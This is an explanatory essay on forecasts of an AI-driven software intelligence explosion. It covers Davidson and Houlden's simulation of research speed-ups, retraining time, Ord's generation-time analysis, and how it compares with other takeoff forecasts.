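How much progress automated research could make in a year depends on *r*, how fast research is moving once AI takes over, how much further software can improve, and how long each round of improvement takes. With an *r* of 0.6, progress slows from the start, but a company whose research suddenly runs eight times as fast would still gain more in its first year than a company with an *r* of 1.2 whose research only doubles in speed.

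### Simulating the first year

Forethought's simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, starts when AI has taken over all of a company's AI research, and holds the number of chips fixed. It measures software in doublings, each worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months in these units, and that full automation shortens this at once. After that:

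next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Its median is 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. The returns *r* start at a median of 1.2 and fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit.

The size of the initial speed-up depends on what "full automation" means. Davidson and Houlden define it as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their model, this 900-fold increase in thinking makes progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by another 5.5, a larger gain because faster thinking doesn't duplicate work.

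Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a 10-fold initial speed-up when asked for the total, and 28-fold when asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements. This choice rests on a few people's guesses and a simple formula, yet doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast.

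The simulation attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. If the number of chips stops growing, software has to improve twice as fast to maintain the recent overall pace. A steady eightfold speed-up would therefore produce four years of progress in one year, and a steady 32-fold speed-up would produce 16. With an *r* of 0.6, an eightfold speed-up fades quickly, but by the formula above it produces about a year and a half of progress in the first year. A twofold speed-up with an *r* of 1.2 produces about 1.1 years.

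### How much better software could get

To estimate the remaining room for improvement, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's brain does about 10^24 FLOP of computation while growing up and learning. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, and then matches an expert while running on as much compute as the expert's brain uses, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a person's learning. Both figures are uncertain, so they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude for the gap.

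Human learning could also be far more efficient. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. The Chinchilla study recommends about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable number in a model. By that standard, the brain has far too little data for its size, and a smaller network with more data could match it with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. Brains may not follow the same rule, so Davidson and Houlden lower the bottom of this range to a factor of 10. Their other estimates are rougher.

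| Possible improvement on human learning | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000× |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10× |
| Better explanations and demonstrations | 3 to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10× |
| A fundamentally better learning method | 3 to 30× |
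| Copies that share their thoughts directly | 3 to 10× |

These gains multiply to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI training and human learning gives 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

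This is probably the weakest part of the simulation. The comparison suggests that large improvements are possible, but not that AI researchers could find them on a fixed set of chips. Ord lists several reasons progress could stop much earlier. For example, even the best possible neural network might be far worse than some other kind of program, and training data might lack the information needed for some skills.

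### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. They also ran two variants, one that accounts for the time it takes to train each new model and one in which AI's contribution to research grows over five years instead of arriving all at once.

| Version | 3 or more years of progress within a year | Within four months | 10 or more years within a year | Within four months |
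|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| Gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Roughly three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and roughly three more separated ChatGPT from o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. In an acceleration, the same amount of progress would start from systems that already match top human researchers.

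The roughly 60% chance of compressing three years of progress into one depends mostly on the initial speed-up, though it happens to match the chance that *r* starts above 1. At the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. With those values, *r* falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after less than two orders of magnitude of progress, and the pace never reaches twice its starting value. Somebody who thinks *r* is slightly below 1 should therefore expect almost as much progress in the first year as somebody who thinks it is slightly above. If data problems made everything take twice as long, which Davidson regards as close to the worst case, a steady eightfold speed-up would give two years of progress instead of four.

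Fitting ten years of progress into one year depends much more on *r* and on how far software is from its limit. In 40% of the simulations, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so this can't happen. In the others, it usually requires returns to stay high until software is close to its limit. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI, since in their model that would take 30 orders of magnitude of improvement.

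The gradual version gives higher odds of ten years of progress, even though people and weaker AI systems find many of the easy improvements first. Because this version starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden give it a higher median *r* (1.7) and put the limit 9 to 19 years of progress away. These inputs probably explain the higher odds, so the odds aren't evidence that gradual automation is more explosive than sudden automation.

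### The time it takes to train a new model

Better training methods don't improve the AIs doing the research until the company trains a new model with those methods. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the length of a leading training run at about three months. If training always took that long, it would soon account for most of the time between one generation of AI and the next.

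A company can use some of its software gains to shorten training. If its methods become twice as efficient, it can train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time on the same chips. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before research moves twice as fast. The company can use a sixth doubling to halve the training time, so that the whole cycle takes half as long. Progress still accelerates, but each halving of the cycle takes six doublings instead of five.

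Retraining slows progress most in scenarios where progress would otherwise accelerate fastest. If research speed doubled with every doubling of software, retraining would increase the number of doublings needed from one to two. This calculation assumes that a company can always finish a training run sooner by spreading it across more chips. If some steps have to happen one after another, training could slow the loop much more.

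Forethought also tested a case in which automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In this case, software initially doubles about once a month, and half the chips are always retraining the AI. The table gives the time until software in the model reaches infinity, which stands in for the end of the explosion.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run takes 100 days | First training run takes 30 days |
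|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter. Companies could still improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for instance by running it more efficiently or giving it better tools. If those improvements are large, the explosion could be faster.

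Longer training runs also mean that each generation of AI has to improve more to fit three years of progress into one. Three years of progress is 24 doublings of software in the simulation's units. If generations are three months apart, a company gets only four in a year, so each has to be worth 64 times as many copies as the one before. If they are one month apart, each has to be worth only four times as many.

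### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

The time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, which Ord calls the generation time, also determines what kind of acceleration is possible. In the usual equation, the absolute growth of *A* is proportional to a power of *A*. If that power is above 1, *A* goes to infinity on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

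Ord gives an example that grows faster than any exponential but has no such date:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*

Dividing both sides by *A* gives its percentage growth rate, which equals log *A*. This rate keeps rising as *A* grows, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. The rate is also the speed at which log *A* increases, so log *A* grows in proportion to itself, and therefore exponentially. If *A* goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 after the second and 100 million after the third. Each squaring takes a year, and reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, so *A* is finite on every date.

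The usual equation can't represent this case, because *A* × log *A* grows faster than *A* but eventually more slowly than *A* raised to any power above 1, even 1.001. When *A* is about 22,000, *A* × log *A* behaves locally like *A*^1.1, so an analyst who fitted a power to data from around that point would wrongly predict a singularity.

AI research might follow this pattern if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew, for example by using the others' results. Real research goes in rounds, which makes growth without a singularity much more likely. Ord thinks the pattern would be a minor curiosity if research were continuous, since a little duplicated work would break it.

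If each round of improvement takes at least a month, a company completes at most 12 rounds a year. Each round improves the AI by a finite amount, so the total improvement in a year is finite, no matter how large the individual improvements are. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no upper limit. When the rounds shorten fast enough, a fixed improvement in each one is enough for a singularity.

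Ord considers it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the code around a model in seconds, but that is a tiny part of AI research and would soon run out of improvements. Better training takes months, and a new way of making chips takes decades. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the generation time, then continue at a fast exponential rate once it can't get much shorter, and eventually level off as software nears its limit.

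Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity. A measurement of *r* above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but it covers only a limited range and can't show how the process behaves beyond it. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. A minimum generation time wouldn't make the process safe, though, because steady research at ten times the human pace would still bring a decade of progress every year.

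Unlimited gains in running efficiency would also increase the number of AI workers without making them smarter. Ord points out that they might still do badly at tasks that nobody can grade reliably, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters use different units. At the recent pace, a tenfold software gain equals roughly a year of progress, and a 100,000-fold gain equals five. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the fastest forecast here in *Takeoff Forecast*, which they wrote as research for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop.

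| Source | Judgement | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* | acceleration ends before a tenfold gain | extra thinking is a poor replacement for experiments |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | about 15% for a 100,000-fold gain in a year | large gains need larger experiments and training runs |
| Forethought | about 60% for 3 years of progress in one, 20% for 10 | full automation makes software progress about eight times as fast, and software is far from its limits |
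| Kokotajlo and Lifland | about a year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence | AI becomes far better than people at choosing and interpreting experiments |

Erdil and Barnett's low figure follows from an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which they borrowed from manufacturing. They add that decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment have automated much of research without speeding up science dramatically. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, weakens this argument. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about when acceleration ends, research could by then be moving several times faster than today.

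Ho illustrates why a shortage of computing power matters with the example of training models on human feedback or to reason at length. Either kind of training might have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important for larger ones, so researchers limited to small models might not have discovered its value. Forethought's simulation gives a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and an 18% chance of ten, so its chance of five must lie between those figures, above Ho's 15%. The gap between the two forecasts could be fairly small, and computing power accounts for at least part of it.

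Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people alone would need to reach each milestone, then divide by how much AI would speed up the research. They estimate that people would need about 19 years on fixed hardware to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. AI would make research 25 times as fast at the start of that step and 250 times as fast at the end, so the step would take about four months. The last step, to superintelligence, would take people 95 years, but research would be 2,000 times as fast by the end.

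These estimates are mostly judgements, and their ranges are very wide. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Forethought's simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median, so the two forecasts overlap considerably.

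The forecasters later became more cautious about this mechanism. In their earlier 2025 forecast, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced that forecast in December, estimates that each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, based on how fast it has moved through the human range at other skills. The new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median, but not all of that probability is for a software-only explosion, because companies in the model can also keep adding chips.

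Evidence from 2026, such as the rapid improvement in research taste that Jaffe and Sherburn measured on small problems, has pushed expectations back towards the faster forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they raised this to about 75% in July. By November, however, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's estimate implied that AI's boost to research was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This evidence makes an early start to the acceleration more likely, but how far progress would go on a fixed stock of chips still depends on whether better research taste can make up for a shortage of experiments.
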